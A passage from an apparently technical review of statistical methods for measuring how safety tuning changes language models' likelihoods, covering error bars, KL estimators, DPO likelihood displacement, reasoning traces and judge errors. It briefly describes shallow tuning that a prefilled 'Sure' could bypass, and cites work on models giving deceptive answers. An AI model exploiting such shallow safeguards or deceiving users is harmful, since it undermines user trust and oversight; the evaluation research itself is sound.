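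The minimum is lower for a model that becomes safer but not completely safe. In the earlier example with two possible replies, raising the safe probability from 0.3 to 0.98 gave a KL divergence of 1.09 nats, while raising it to 1 would have given 1.20. The formula also applies to each prompt separately. Qwen3-0.6B gave harmful replies to 68% of the prompts in one benchmark that Lee and colleagues used, so its average α was about 0.32. The average minimum over those prompts is at least −log 0.32, or 1.1 nats, and it is higher if α varies between prompts. Both α and the minimum depend on the judge used to decide which replies are safe.

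The bound applies to whole replies sampled from the safe model, so it cannot be compared with a mean per token or with a curve along a fixed harmful answer. But it helps explain why tuning might stay shallow. Suppose the starting model opens with "I" 40% of the time and "Sure" 60% of the time. If 94% of the replies that start with "I" are safe, but only 4% of those that start with "Sure" are, then α is 0.4. Under p⁺, the model still says "Sure" 6% of the time but always continues with a safe reply. About 0.67 of the 0.92 nats come from the first token, so even the smallest possible change is concentrated at the opening.

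A model that never opens with "Sure" and gives only safe replies after "I" has a divergence of −log(0.4 × 0.94), or 0.98 nats, just 0.06 above the minimum. It can keep the starting model's behaviour after "Sure" unchanged without increasing its divergence, because it never samples a reply that opens with that word. A training penalty on KL divergence would barely distinguish this model from p⁺, but if a user supplied the word "Sure", this model would give a harmful reply 96% of the time and p⁺ never would.

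## Estimating the error of the average ratio

A tuning shift averaged over a few hundred prompts is an estimate, because other prompts, or other replies to the same prompts, would have given a different average. Researchers usually measure this uncertainty with the standard error, which is the standard deviation the average would have across many repetitions of the study with new texts. If the texts are a fair sample, an interval of 1.96 standard errors either side of the average contains the true value in about 95% of such repetitions.

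### Variation from prompts, replies and length

Scoring involves almost no chance. A model gives the same text the same log-likelihood every time, apart from rounding, so the variation comes from the choice of texts. Suppose a researcher has n prompts and m independent pairs of reference replies for each. Then

variance of the mean shift = (prompt variance) / n + (reply variance) / (n × m)

The prompt variance is how much the shift varies from one prompt to another, after averaging over all the pairs someone could have written for each prompt. The reply variance is how much the shift varies between pairs for the same prompt. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives the same split for tests in which a model samples several answers to each question. Sampling more answers per question reduces only the error that comes from variation between answers to the same question.

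The table uses assumed standard deviations of 10 nats between prompts and 15 nats between pairs. With 200 prompts and one pair each, the standard error is √((100 + 225) / 200), or 1.27 nats.

| Prompts | Pairs per prompt | Total pairs | Standard error (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 1.27 |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 0.85 |
| 200 | No limit | No limit | 0.71 |
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.57 |

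Writing five pairs per prompt reduces the error slightly more than doubling the number of prompts does, but it takes 1,000 pairs instead of 400. For a fixed number of pairs, the error is smallest with one pair on each of as many prompts as possible. More pairs per prompt make sense when prompts are expensive, such as when an expert has to write them. If a new prompt costs c times as much as a new pair, the best number of pairs per prompt is √c times the ratio of the two standard deviations. Here that is 1.5 × √c, or four to five pairs when c is 9.

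Forming more pairs from the same replies does not reduce the error of the average. Five safe and five unsafe replies can form 25 pairs, but the mean shift over all 25 equals the mean over five matched pairs, because both are the average change in the safe replies minus the average change in the unsafe ones.

Reply length can account for much of the reply variance. Suppose each additional token in a harmful answer adds 0.1 nats to the shift, and the lengths of the answers to a prompt have a standard deviation of 120 tokens. Length then contributes a standard deviation of 12 nats, which is 144 of the 225 squared nats of reply variance. Matching the lengths, or adjusting each shift to a common length by regression, would reduce the reply standard deviation from 15 to 9 nats. The standard error with one pair per prompt would fall from 1.27 to 0.95, but the result would describe only answers of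 the chosen length.

The formula should include the prompt variance only if the prompts represent a larger population. NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from generalised accuracy, which is accuracy on the wider set of questions the benchmark represents. By the same reasoning, a developer who cares only about these 200 prompts can drop the first term, which leaves a standard error of 0.47 nats with five pairs per prompt. A claim about harmful requests in general needs both terms.

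### Scoring both models on the same pairs

The tuning shift is a difference between two log-ratios, so its spread depends on how closely they move together. If the log-ratio has a standard deviation of σ under each model, and the correlation between the two models across pairs is ρ, the standard deviation of the difference is

σ × √(2 − 2ρ)

With a correlation of 0.8, the standard deviation of the shift is 0.63σ. If the researcher scored the base model on one set of pairs and the tuned model on an independent set, the correlation would be 0 and the standard deviation would be 1.41σ. Separate sets would therefore each need five times as many pairs for the same precision. In the earlier example, the shift has a total standard deviation of 18 nats, so a correlation of 0.8 would put σ at 28.5 nats. Using separate sets of the same size would raise the standard error from 1.27 to 2.85 nats.

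Pairing reduces the error because the subtraction removes effects common to both models, such as that of a rare surname. The reduction is smaller when tuning changes the spread. If the standard deviation were 20 nats before tuning and 40 after it, the difference would have a standard deviation of 27 nats with pairing and a correlation of 0.8, compared with 45 nats for separate sets.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) reports that two models had to differ by 11 percentage points on HumanEval, a test with 164 programming problems, to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance with one answer per problem and an unpaired analysis. Pairing reduced this to 8 points, and adding averaging over many answers reduced it to between 2 and 4. Averaging removes the randomness of sampled answers. Fixed reference replies have no such randomness, so a researcher who scores them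 gets the benefit of averaging without the extra work.

### An interval from resampled prompts

The five pairs for a prompt are not independent observations, because a prompt that gives a large shift with one pair tends to give a large shift with the others. Treating all 1,000 pairs in the example as independent would give a standard error of 0.57 nats instead of 0.85, making the interval a third too narrow. The mistake can be larger in practice. On three tests with groups of related questions, Miller found that the correct standard errors were 1.1, 1.9 and 3.05 times those calculated by assuming independence.

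Resampling whole prompts, a form of the method that statisticians call the bootstrap, avoids the mistake:

1. Compute the shift for every pair and group the results by prompt.
2. Draw 200 prompts at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. Each prompt brings all its pairs, with the scores from both models.
3. Average the shifts in this new set.
4. Repeat several thousand times and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the averages.

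In the example, the interval would extend about 1.7 nats on either side of the mean. Miller considers resampling unnecessary for a simple average over many questions, because a formula gives nearly the same answer. The formula takes the average shift for each prompt and divides the standard deviation of those averages by √n. Resampling is more useful for a median or another statistic with no simple formula.

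The researcher should resample the largest groups of related texts. If several prompts are translations of one request, or put it into different jailbreak templates, the researcher should draw each request together with all its prompts. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, follows this rule when testing whether further training has changed a model's behaviour. Most of the questions have six paraphrases, and Kaplan resamples the questions, not the paraphrases.

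Kaplan also runs a null test, which compares two independent samples from the same model and should find no difference. With fixed replies, the test would always pass because both runs would give identical scores. A more informative version would pair two safe replies to each prompt, taken from different sources. If the mean shift were clearly different from zero, it would measure a change in preferred wording and indicate how much of the safe-unsafe shift could have the same cause.

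An overall average can hide a change that affects only some prompts. In a preliminary run covering seven kinds of behaviour, Kaplan found clear shifts in two, while the overall score did not move. A separate interval for each category of harmful request guards against missing such a change.

An alternative to resampling is a mixed-effects model, which treats prompts and replies as random draws and estimates both variances together. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, apply such models to AI benchmarks and also use them to estimate each item's difficulty. These models need stronger assumptions. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) explains that a simple version assumes items are equally similar within every group. The clustered formula that Miller uses doesn't need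 this assumption, so it still estimates the right overall variance when some groups are much more repetitive than others.

### Why mean perplexity is unstable

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss per token, so averaging perplexities gives far more weight to the texts with the highest loss. Suppose nine replies have a loss of 1.5 nats per token and a tenth has a loss of 5. The table shows three summaries of the ten replies, and how each changes if the tenth reply's loss rises to 6.

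| Summary | Tenth reply at 5 nats | Tenth reply at 6 nats |
|---|---|---|
| Mean perplexity | 18.9 | 44.4 |
| Exponential of the mean loss | 6.4 | 7.0 |
| Median perplexity | 4.5 | 4.5 |

The tenth reply accounts for 79% of the first mean perplexity, which therefore describes none of the ten replies well. Adding prompts reduces the error slowly. If losses follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 nat per token, the standard error of the mean perplexity over 200 replies is about 9% of its value. With a standard deviation of 2 nats, it is about 52%, whereas the exponential of the mean loss has an error of only about 14%. Belo and colleagues report a similarly wide spread for one edited version of Phi-3, with a mean unsafe perplexity of 123 and a standard deviation of 699.

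Taking logs before averaging solves most of the problem, though log-likelihoods can have outliers too. *Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations (2024)* found that outliers made estimates based on log-likelihood values brittle, and that ranks were much less sensitive to them. The median shift across prompts is also less sensitive to outliers than the mean. But when the shifts follow a normal distribution, the median's standard error is about 25% larger than the mean's, which is equivalent to losing more than a third of the prompts.

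The median should be taken over prompts, not over the tokens within a reply. *When Mean CE Fails* (2026) recommends the median loss per token as a measure of a model's general quality, because a few very unexpected tokens can dominate the mean. In safety tuning, the change in those few tokens may be the effect we want to measure. In the earlier embezzlement example, the log-probability of "Sure" fell by 6.91 nats, but the median change over the six tokens was only −0.17 nats.

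The unsafe win rate is robust for a different reason, which is that each prompt counts as 0 or 1, so no single text can have much influence. For a win rate w on n independent prompts, the standard error is √(w(1 − w) / n). With a win rate of 22% on 1,000 prompts, the standard error is 1.3 percentage points and the 95% interval runs from 19.4% to 24.6%. The formula fails near 0% and 100%. At a win rate of 0% it gives an interval of zero width, although the true rate could still be about 0.3% or a little more after 1,000 prompts.

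The error of a change in win rate is determined by the prompts where the more likely reply changes. Suppose the win rate falls from 78% to 22% because the safe reply becomes the more likely one on 58% of prompts and the less likely one on 2%. The variance of the change is (0.58 + 0.02 − 0.56²) / n, so the interval with 1,000 prompts is ±3.3 percentage points. Because the win rate ignores how much more likely one reply is than the other, it is best reported with the mean and median log-ratios.

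### Estimating KL divergence from samples

The KL divergence of the tuned model from the base model requires another kind of average, over replies that the tuned model writes. Write p for the tuned model and q for the base model. The plain estimate uses M sampled replies y₁ to y_M:

plain estimate = (1/M) × Σ log [p(yᵢ) / q(yᵢ)]

This estimate is unbiased, meaning its average over many repetitions equals the true divergence, but a single estimate can be far off. In the earlier example with two replies, where the true divergence is 1.09 nats, one sample gives 1.18 nats if the reply is safe and −3.56 if it is unsafe. Single-sample estimates are negative 2% of the time and have a standard deviation of 0.66 nats.

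A popular alternative, from John Schulman, adds q(y)/p(y) − 1 to each log-ratio. The added term averages zero, and the sum is never negative. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) reports that this estimate has a lower mean squared error than the plain one at small sample sizes. After safety tuning, however, it can vary much more than the plain estimate. In the two-reply example, the unsafe reply is 35 times as probable under the base model as under the tuned model, so it contributes 30.4 nats while the safe reply contributes 0.49. The average is still 1.09, but the standard deviation rises from 0.66 to 4.2 nats. Importance sampling, which uses such ratios as weights, can be unstable for the same reason.

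### Computing each next-token divergence exactly

Amini and colleagues reduce the noise with probabilities that the models have already produced. Their derivation starts by splitting the log-ratio of a sampled reply into one term per token, as in the previous section. Each term depends on the token that the program happened to draw at position t. Given the earlier tokens, its average over every token that the program could have drawn is D_t, the KL divergence at that position, now computed along the tuned model's own reply. Both models give their full next-token distributions, so this average is exact. Replacing each random term with its average gives the new estimate:

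Rao-Blackwellised estimate = (1/M) × Σ (D₁ + D₂ + … for reply i)

The name comes from the Rao–Blackwell theorem, which is about replacing an estimate with its average given part of the data. Replacing each term this way leaves its expected value unchanged, so the new estimate is also unbiased. It can't be negative, since every D_t is a KL divergence. Computing it takes a sum over the vocabulary at each position, but no additional runs of either network.

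In the earlier first-token example, the plain estimate is 2.94 nats if the tuned model draws "I", −6.91 if it draws "Sure" and −2.84 if it draws anything else. The exact calculation gives 2.66 whichever token the model draws. Its results at later positions still vary between samples because the earlier tokens differ.

Amini and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, before and after training it to write positive film reviews. They drew 4,000 samples for each of 512 prompts. The average divergence was 6.76 nats. With one sample per prompt, the method cut the standard deviation of this average from 0.16 to 0.11 nats, which reduced the variance by about half. Schulman's estimate, with its usual setting, had a standard deviation of 2.54.

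They also claimed to prove that the new estimate never has a higher variance than the plain one. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (Re, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the earlier paper, shows with a small counterexample that this is wrong. The tuned model writes "ax" or "bx" with probability 1/2 each, and the base model gives "ax" 1/4, "bx" 1/4 and "bz" 1/2. Both of the tuned model's replies have a log-ratio of log 2, so the plain estimate is always 0.69 nats. For "bx", the first token contributes −0.41 and the second 1.10. The new estimate replaces the first term with its average over "a" and "b", which is 0.14, and leaves the second unchanged, so it gives 0.14 nats for "ax" and 1.24 for "bx". Averaging a term reduces its variance, but it can increase the variance of the sum by removing a negative correlation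 between the terms.

The method still helps in most cases. When Re and colleagues reproduced the film-review experiment, the standard deviation fell from 3.32 to 2.05 nats. Their figures are larger than those of Amini and colleagues because they appear to describe single prompts, and an average over 512 prompts varies about 23 times less. Tests with replies of up to 256 tokens gave very different savings.

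| Models compared | Variance relative to the plain estimate |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 before and after film-review training | 0.86 |
| Tülu 3 before and after DPO | 0.77 |
| Gemma 2 before and after further preference training | 0.32 |
| Consecutive rounds of Gemma 2 training | 0.06 to 0.11 |

The new estimate reduces variance most when the two models are similar, so it may help least when comparing a pretrained model with its safety-tuned version. Its variance was higher than the plain estimate's on 1.5% of prompts across all the model pairs, and on 12.3% of prompts for Tülu 3.

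Re and colleagues recommend a weighted combination of the two estimates:

combined estimate = plain − α × (plain − Rao-Blackwellised)

Setting α to 0 gives the plain estimate, and setting it to 1 gives the Rao-Blackwellised one. The α that minimises the variance gives an estimate whose variance is no higher than either of these, and in the counterexample that α is 0. In the film-review experiment, a fitted α lowered the standard deviation further, from 2.05 to 1.90 nats. Fitting α on the samples used for the estimate can introduce bias, so the researchers fit it on one part of the data and apply it to another.

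### Error that more data does not reduce

The standard errors above cover only variation within the study. If every safe reply comes from one refusal template, or every unsafe reply from one writer, that choice affects all prompts equally, so adding prompts does not average out its effect. Suppose the choice moves the mean shift by 2 nats, the standard deviations are 10 and 15 nats as before, and each prompt has one pair. Adding prompts then narrows the 95% interval around a value that is off by 2 nats, so the interval contains the true value 65% of the time with 200 prompts, 12% with 800 and 0.1% with 2,000.

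Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found the same pattern in benchmarks that use language models as judges. In a safety benchmark, differences between three judges accounted for 44% of the variance in the average score, while the wording of the judges' instructions accounted for less than 0.5%. In that benchmark and another on political content, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small. Averaging over several judges reduced the error more than adding test items did. The equivalent for reference replies is to take pairs from several independent sources and treat the source as another level of variation, whose variance is divided by the number of sources.

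Taking reference replies from several sources helps only if the sources' differences average out around the replies that matter. If none of the sources resembles what the model writes, the error remains, and no calculation on the reference replies alone can detect it. Messing likewise treats outside evidence as necessary for judging whether test items cover the right thing. With 100,000 prompts, the shift for the apologetic refusals discussed earlier would have an interval of only about ±0.1 nats, but users of a model that has stopped apologising would hardly ever see such a refusal.

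## Checking the ratio against replies the model writes

Using more prompts makes the estimate of the average shift more precise, but it cannot show whether the shift predicts the replies that users see. Some studies rely only on scored replies. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) treated the highest-scoring of six prewritten replies as the model's choice and generated no text. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) used the average log-ratio between a refusal and a helpful answer as evidence that a training method had weakened a model's preference for refusing harmless requests. Such conclusions apply to the model's behaviour only if the scored texts are representative of everything else it could write.

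### One text and a set of texts

Suppose a tuned model answers a harmful request with one particular refusal 40% of the time. It also has 1,000 harmful wordings, each with a probability of 0.0005. The refusal is 800 times as probable as any harmful wording, so every pairing of the two gives a log ratio of 6.7 nats in favour of safety. But the harmful wordings have a total probability of 0.5, so the model replies harmfully at least half the time.

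A simple identity connects the two facts. Write P(S) and P(U) for the total probabilities of all safe and all unsafe replies, and R for the safe-unsafe log-ratio of one pair. Let c_s be the share of P(S) that belongs to the safe reference reply, and c_u the share of P(U) that belongs to the unsafe one. Then

log [P(S) / P(U)] = R − log c_s + log c_u

If the remaining 0.1 of probability in the example goes to other safe replies, then P(S) is 0.5, c_s is 0.8 and c_u is 0.001. The right-hand side is 6.685 + 0.223 − 6.908, or 0, which corresponds to even odds. Subtracting the base model's version of the identity from the tuned model's gives

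change in log [P(S) / P(U)] = tuning shift − change in log c_s + change in log c_u

The tuning shift therefore equals the change in the log-odds of a safe reply only if the two shares stay the same or their changes cancel. Safety tuning tends to change the shares because it concentrates refusals on a few templates. If the reference refusal makes up one in 10,000 of the base model's safe replies and one in five of the tuned model's, the change in wording alone adds 7.6 nats to the shift.

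A large gain in likelihood can also leave behaviour unchanged if the text was extremely unlikely to begin with. A refusal whose log-probability rises from −60 to −44 nats becomes almost nine million times as probable, but the model will still practically never write it. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) rewrote harmless prompts to make one fixed refusal more likely. They treated its likelihood only as a proxy and also checked how often the model refused when writing its own replies.

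Even a correct ranking of the totals does not determine which reply the model gives in a single sample. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) scores complete candidate answers, including the end token, and then samples from the model to show that it can give a false answer while assigning the true one a higher probability.

### When the safe reply also becomes less likely

The log-ratio can rise while a model becomes less safe. In this made-up example, both reference replies lose probability, but the unsafe one loses more.

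| | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Safe text | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Unsafe text | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| Both together | 0.011 | 0.001001 |
| Log-ratio (nats) | 2.3 | 6.9 |

About 91% of the probability that the two texts had before tuning has moved to replies the researcher did not score. The log-ratio is the same whether those replies are more polite refusals or instructions for a crime. The change would count as progress under DPO, because the loss for this pair falls from 0.69 to 0.49 with β at 0.1.

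This is the likelihood displacement mentioned earlier. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call it benign when the replies that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic when they are much worse. They produced the catastrophic kind with a single prompt and one-word answers. They first trained each model on the preferred answers, then used DPO to teach it to prefer one word over another. In OLMo-1B, training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained probability.

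In their explanation, the network turns the prompt into a list of numbers, called a hidden embedding, and each token in the vocabulary has its own list. A token's logit is the inner product of the two lists, found by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the list for "No" minus the list for "Never".

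Suppose each list has only two entries, one for disagreement and one for plainness. "No" is (1, 1), "Never" is (2, 0) and "Yes" is (−1, 1). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (−1, 1), which points towards agreement because "Never" expresses disagreement more strongly. If training moves the hidden embedding by twice this difference, the probabilities change as follows.

| Token | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
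|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0 | 0.85 | 0.13 |
| Never | −4 | 0.05 | 0.0001 |
| Yes | +4 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

The log-ratio of "No" to "Never" has risen by 4 nats, as intended, but the model now usually writes "Yes". The same thing can happen whenever the preferred and rejected replies are similar, because subtracting their log-probabilities cancels any change common to both.

For longer replies, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score called CHES. It adds up the hidden embeddings along each reply, takes the inner product of the two sums, and subtracts the squared length of the preferred reply's sum. They trained models on sets of 512 pairs, each set with a different range of scores. Preferred replies lost more likelihood in the sets with higher scores. The number of edits needed to turn one reply into the other had no such relationship with this loss.

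They then tried to make two chat models refuse more often. For each unsafe prompt in a public benchmark, they sampled two replies from the model and labeled one as preferred. They preferred refusals to non-refusals, and used a reward model to choose when both replies were refusals or neither was. Both models already refused most of the prompts, so both replies were refusals in over 70% of the pairs. Training on these pairs with DPO instead lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts, from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Refusals fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts.

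The experiment is clear evidence that a model can succeed at its training objective and become less safe. It is weaker evidence against the safe-unsafe log-ratio, because most of the margins that DPO widened were between two refusals. Scoring a refusal against a harmful answer might have revealed the decline. When Razin and colleagues trained on human-labeled pairs from more varied models, the preferred replies became more likely and the refusal rate did not collapse.

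### Preventing displacement

As one remedy, Razin and colleagues trained on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, and the models then refused more often than before training. Adding a supervised term to the loss, which rewards a higher likelihood for the preferred reply, also prevented the drop but raised refusals less. Filtering discards most of the data. In *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) look for a use for the discarded pairs. Their method tries small random changes to the model and checks whether each one makes the preferred reply more likely and the rejected one less likely. The likelihoods of individual pairs were consistent with less displacement.

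Other methods change how training treats the rejected reply. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes a squeezing effect, in which lowering the probability of an already very unlikely reply moves probability towards the tokens the model already favours. The effect is weaker when the model wrote the rejected replies, or when an earlier training stage has made them more likely. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) adjusts how strongly training lowers the probability of each rejected reply, based on the pair's current probabilities. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) changes the penalty for moving away from the starting model and finds less severe displacement than with DPO.

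Some of these remedies make the tuning shift smaller. *DPO-Shift* (2025) proves that its method raises the preferred reply's likelihood but narrows the margin between the two replies. A tuned model with a smaller shift may therefore have been trained better than one with a larger shift.

The margin can also come almost entirely from the rejected reply. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), which combines a form of DPO with a supervised term, the reward for rejected replies fell to −14.2 while the reward for preferred replies stayed within 0.08 of zero. The paper did not test whether displacement would have appeared without the supervised term. It also cites a 2026 comparison by Li in which none of 20 DPO variants beat the original after correction for multiple tests, so preventing displacement may not improve a model overall.

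Displacement does not always make a model less safe. Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, found that DPO and a safety-focused variant, SafeDPO, clearly lowered the likelihood of preferred replies in Gemma-2. Across the eight model families they tested, both methods were still among the best at making models resist harmful prompts, but the models also refused more harmless requests and wrote lower-quality replies. Their own method, which penalises changes in the likelihood of either reply, avoided the decline in likelihood and came close to DPO's safety without those drawbacks.

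A fall in the safe reply's likelihood is therefore a reason to sample replies from the model, but it does not by itself show harm. A fall in the combined probability of the two reference replies is another warning sign. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) tracked this combined probability during training and found that it fell steadily under DPO but stayed high under a bounded version of the loss. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that the probability a rejected reply loses can go to the preferred reply or to a third one, depending on their starting probabilities and on how similarly training affects them. Sampling might reveal that third reply, which cannot be identified from the scores of the two reference replies.

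### Ranking accuracy and win rate

Chen and colleagues directly compared fixed pairs with sampled replies. They measured ranking accuracy on the fixed pairs, or how often the model gives the better reply the higher probability. They measured the win rate on the sampled replies, or how often a judge prefers the model's reply to a competitor's. (The unsafe win rate is a different measure, based on fixed texts.) They trained Pythia 2.8B, an open model, with DPO and had GPT-4 judge 500 of its replies at various points.

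Early in training, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together. Once the model's weights had moved far enough from their starting values, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. The loss on held-out pairs was still falling at that point, so the usual check for overfitting did not detect the decline. In a second experiment, the researchers varied how strongly the loss depended on the starting model. Ranking accuracy and win rate moved together when that dependence was strong.

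Chen and colleagues suggest that pushing the margin too far damages the general writing ability a model gains in pretraining. They also note that a model could in principle learn to classify the pairs perfectly without learning to write good replies. These experiments used general preference data and one size of model, so the point at which the measures stop agreeing may be different for safety. A pretrained model and its finished chat version probably differ much more than two early checkpoints do, so the measures are less likely to agree in the comparison researchers most often want to make.

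Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, give a more general argument from two conditions for judging a model from preference data. First, if each model always gives one fixed reply, the model with the better reply should score higher. Second, each preference should count in proportion to how often the model produces the reply. They prove that only the win rate, or a version that rescales the preference probabilities, meets both conditions. Ranking accuracy on fixed pairs fails the second because it counts pairs even when the model may almost never write either reply.

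Mixing two models shows why the second condition matters. Suppose a service sends 90% of requests to model A, whose replies are always safe, and 10% to model B, whose replies are always harmful. Then 10% of the service's replies are harmful. The table gives made-up probabilities for one pair of reference replies.

| | Safe text | Unsafe text | Log-ratio (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.5 | 0.000001 | 13.1 |
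| Model B | 0.000001 | 0.01 | −9.2 |
| The service | 0.45 | 0.001 | 6.1 |

The average of the two models' log-ratios, weighted by how often the service uses each model, is 10.9 nats, but the service's actual log-ratio is 6.1 nats. The service's ranking accuracy on this pair is 100%, the same as for model A alone. Its unsafe-reply rate, however, is exactly the weighted average of the two models' rates.

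The argument establishes which kind of number should describe a model's output. Researchers can still use the tuning shift to diagnose what training changed, as long as they don't report it as a safety rate. The argument doesn't cover how many samples a researcher needs, which is the main practical problem with rare replies.

### A test on agents' habits

In September 2026, *AGENTHABIT* (Song, Yang and colleagues) tested whether likelihoods could predict how AI agents carry out everyday tasks. Agents performed 86 tasks three times each, and a judge classified their behaviour on 23 points, such as whether they asked the user questions or searched the web. The goal was to predict the most common behaviour on each point.

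They then gave four open models only a question about each habit and scored a written definition of every possible behaviour as the reply. They took the definition with the highest mean log-probability per token as the prediction. These predictions matched the observed behaviour in 28.3% of the 92 combinations of model and habit, while the same models' answers to a multiple-choice questionnaire matched in 45.7%. Choosing at random would match about 33% of the time across the larger group of 14 models that took the questionnaire. With 92 cases the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so the likelihoods did no better than chance.

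Selecting by the sum of the log-probabilities gave the same prediction as selecting by the mean in only 30.4% of cases. Accuracy also varied by habit. The likelihoods correctly predicted emoji use for all four models, but did not correctly predict how any of them handles missing information.

Song and colleagues tested habits, not safety, and they scored descriptions of behaviour instead of replies that an agent might give. A refusal scored after a harmful request is much closer to actual behaviour than such a description is. They also did not run the likelihood test on any model both before and after training. Their study is good evidence against inferring behaviour from the likelihood of a description, but only indirect evidence about the shift caused by tuning.

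### Temperature, truncation and hidden reasoning

Sampled replies depend on settings, such as temperature, that do not affect the usual log-likelihoods. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model begins its reply with "I" 90% of the time and "Sure" 10% of the time, and that only replies beginning with "Sure" are harmful. Sampling divides the log-ratio of the two words by the temperature, so at lower temperatures the model begins with "Sure" less often.

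| Temperature | Harmful replies |
|---|---|
| Near 0 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 1.2% |
| 0.7 | 4.2% |
| 1 | 10% |
| 1.5 | 19% |

A researcher cannot find a whole reply's probability at another temperature by dividing its total log-likelihood by that temperature, because the program rescales the probabilities separately at every position.

Many systems also truncate the distribution. In top-p sampling, the program keeps the most likely tokens until their total probability reaches a threshold p, drops the others and rescales the rest. Suppose the threshold is 0.9. If the model gives "I" a probability of 0.89, the program keeps both words and the model replies harmfully 11% of the time. If tuning raises the probability of "I" to 0.91, the program drops "Sure" and the harmful rate falls to 0, although the log-ratio changes by only 0.22 nats. Raising the probability further would not change what users see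 unless someone changed the threshold or the prompt.

Reasoning models raise a harder problem. When a model writes a reasoning trace z before its answer a, the probability of the answer to a prompt x is a sum over every trace it might have written:

p(a | x) = Σ_z p(z | x) × p(a | x, z)

For a model that reasons before it answers, p(a | x) is the answer's probability averaged over the reasoning traces the model samples. Scoring the answer straight after the prompt leaves out the reasoning, and scoring it after one trace gives its probability for that trace only. Suppose 80% of a model's traces conclude that a request is dangerous, and after these the model gives a particular refusal with probability 0.99. After the other 20%, it gives that refusal with probability 0.05. The refusal's overall probability is about 0.80, but a researcher who scores it after one trace will get 0.99 or 0.05.

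Averaging the answer's probability over many sampled traces gives an unbiased estimate. Averaging its log-likelihoods gives a biased one, which in this example corresponds to a probability of 0.54. Even the unbiased estimate is unreliable when a rare kind of trace leads to the harmful answer. If only one trace in 1,000 does, a sample of 100 traces will miss it about 90% of the time, and scoring loses much of its advantage over sampling. Companies usually hide the traces of commercial models, which makes this calculation impossible.

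Reasoning can change a model's behaviour even when its weights stay the same. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested four sizes of Qwen3, a model whose reasoning users can switch on or off.

| Model size (parameters) | Unsafe answers, reasoning off | Unsafe answers, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 47.1% | 52.8% |
| 1.7 billion | 31.7% | 40.8% |
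| 4 billion | 16.4% | 18.9% |
| 8 billion | 18.3% | 20.0% |

Paired tests found significant differences at the three smaller sizes. A log-ratio computed without reasoning would be the same in both columns, so it could match at most one of them. Latif and colleagues also judged reasoning traces separately from answers, because a refusal can follow harmful reasoning. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* also reports separate scores with and without reasoning.

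### When sampled counts stay at zero

Despite these problems, likelihoods can detect changes that sampling misses. Suppose one tuned model gives harmful replies once in 10,000 samples and its successor does so once in a million. With 1,000 samples from each, there is about a 90% chance that neither produces a harmful reply. If the reference replies keep the same shares of the total probability of safe and harmful replies, the log-ratio rises by 4.6 nats between the two models, more than three times the standard error of 1.27 nats in the earlier example with 200 prompts. Taking many more samples per prompt would also reveal the difference, but it would require much more compute.

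The same sensitivity makes the log-ratio useful during training, when a developer needs to notice a gradual loss of safety, as with the first-token score in *GradShield*. But a researcher cannot check the log-ratio against counts of harmful replies when every count is zero. They have to establish the relationship on harder prompts or less safe checkpoints, where harmful replies are common enough to count, and assume it still holds elsewhere. Displacement or a new style of refusal could break that relationship without any visible sign.

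### Errors made by the judge

The judge may also cause disagreement between the log-ratio and the sampled replies. In *What Counts as Attack Success?* (November 2026), Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues ran eight automated judges on the same replies from two Llama chat models. One researcher had labelled 1,040 of the replies by hand and marked 48 of them (4.6%) as harmful. The judges' agreement with these labels, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.21 to 0.81, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

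OpenAI's moderation tool had the lowest agreement. It missed 35 of the 48 harmful replies and flagged 45 harmless ones, so it flagged 58 replies in total, or 5.6%. That is close to the true rate, but only 13 of the 58 were correct. A judge with the same error rates would flag about 4.5% of replies from a model that never gave a harmful one.

If a judge's error rates are known, a researcher can correct the reported rate:

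corrected rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

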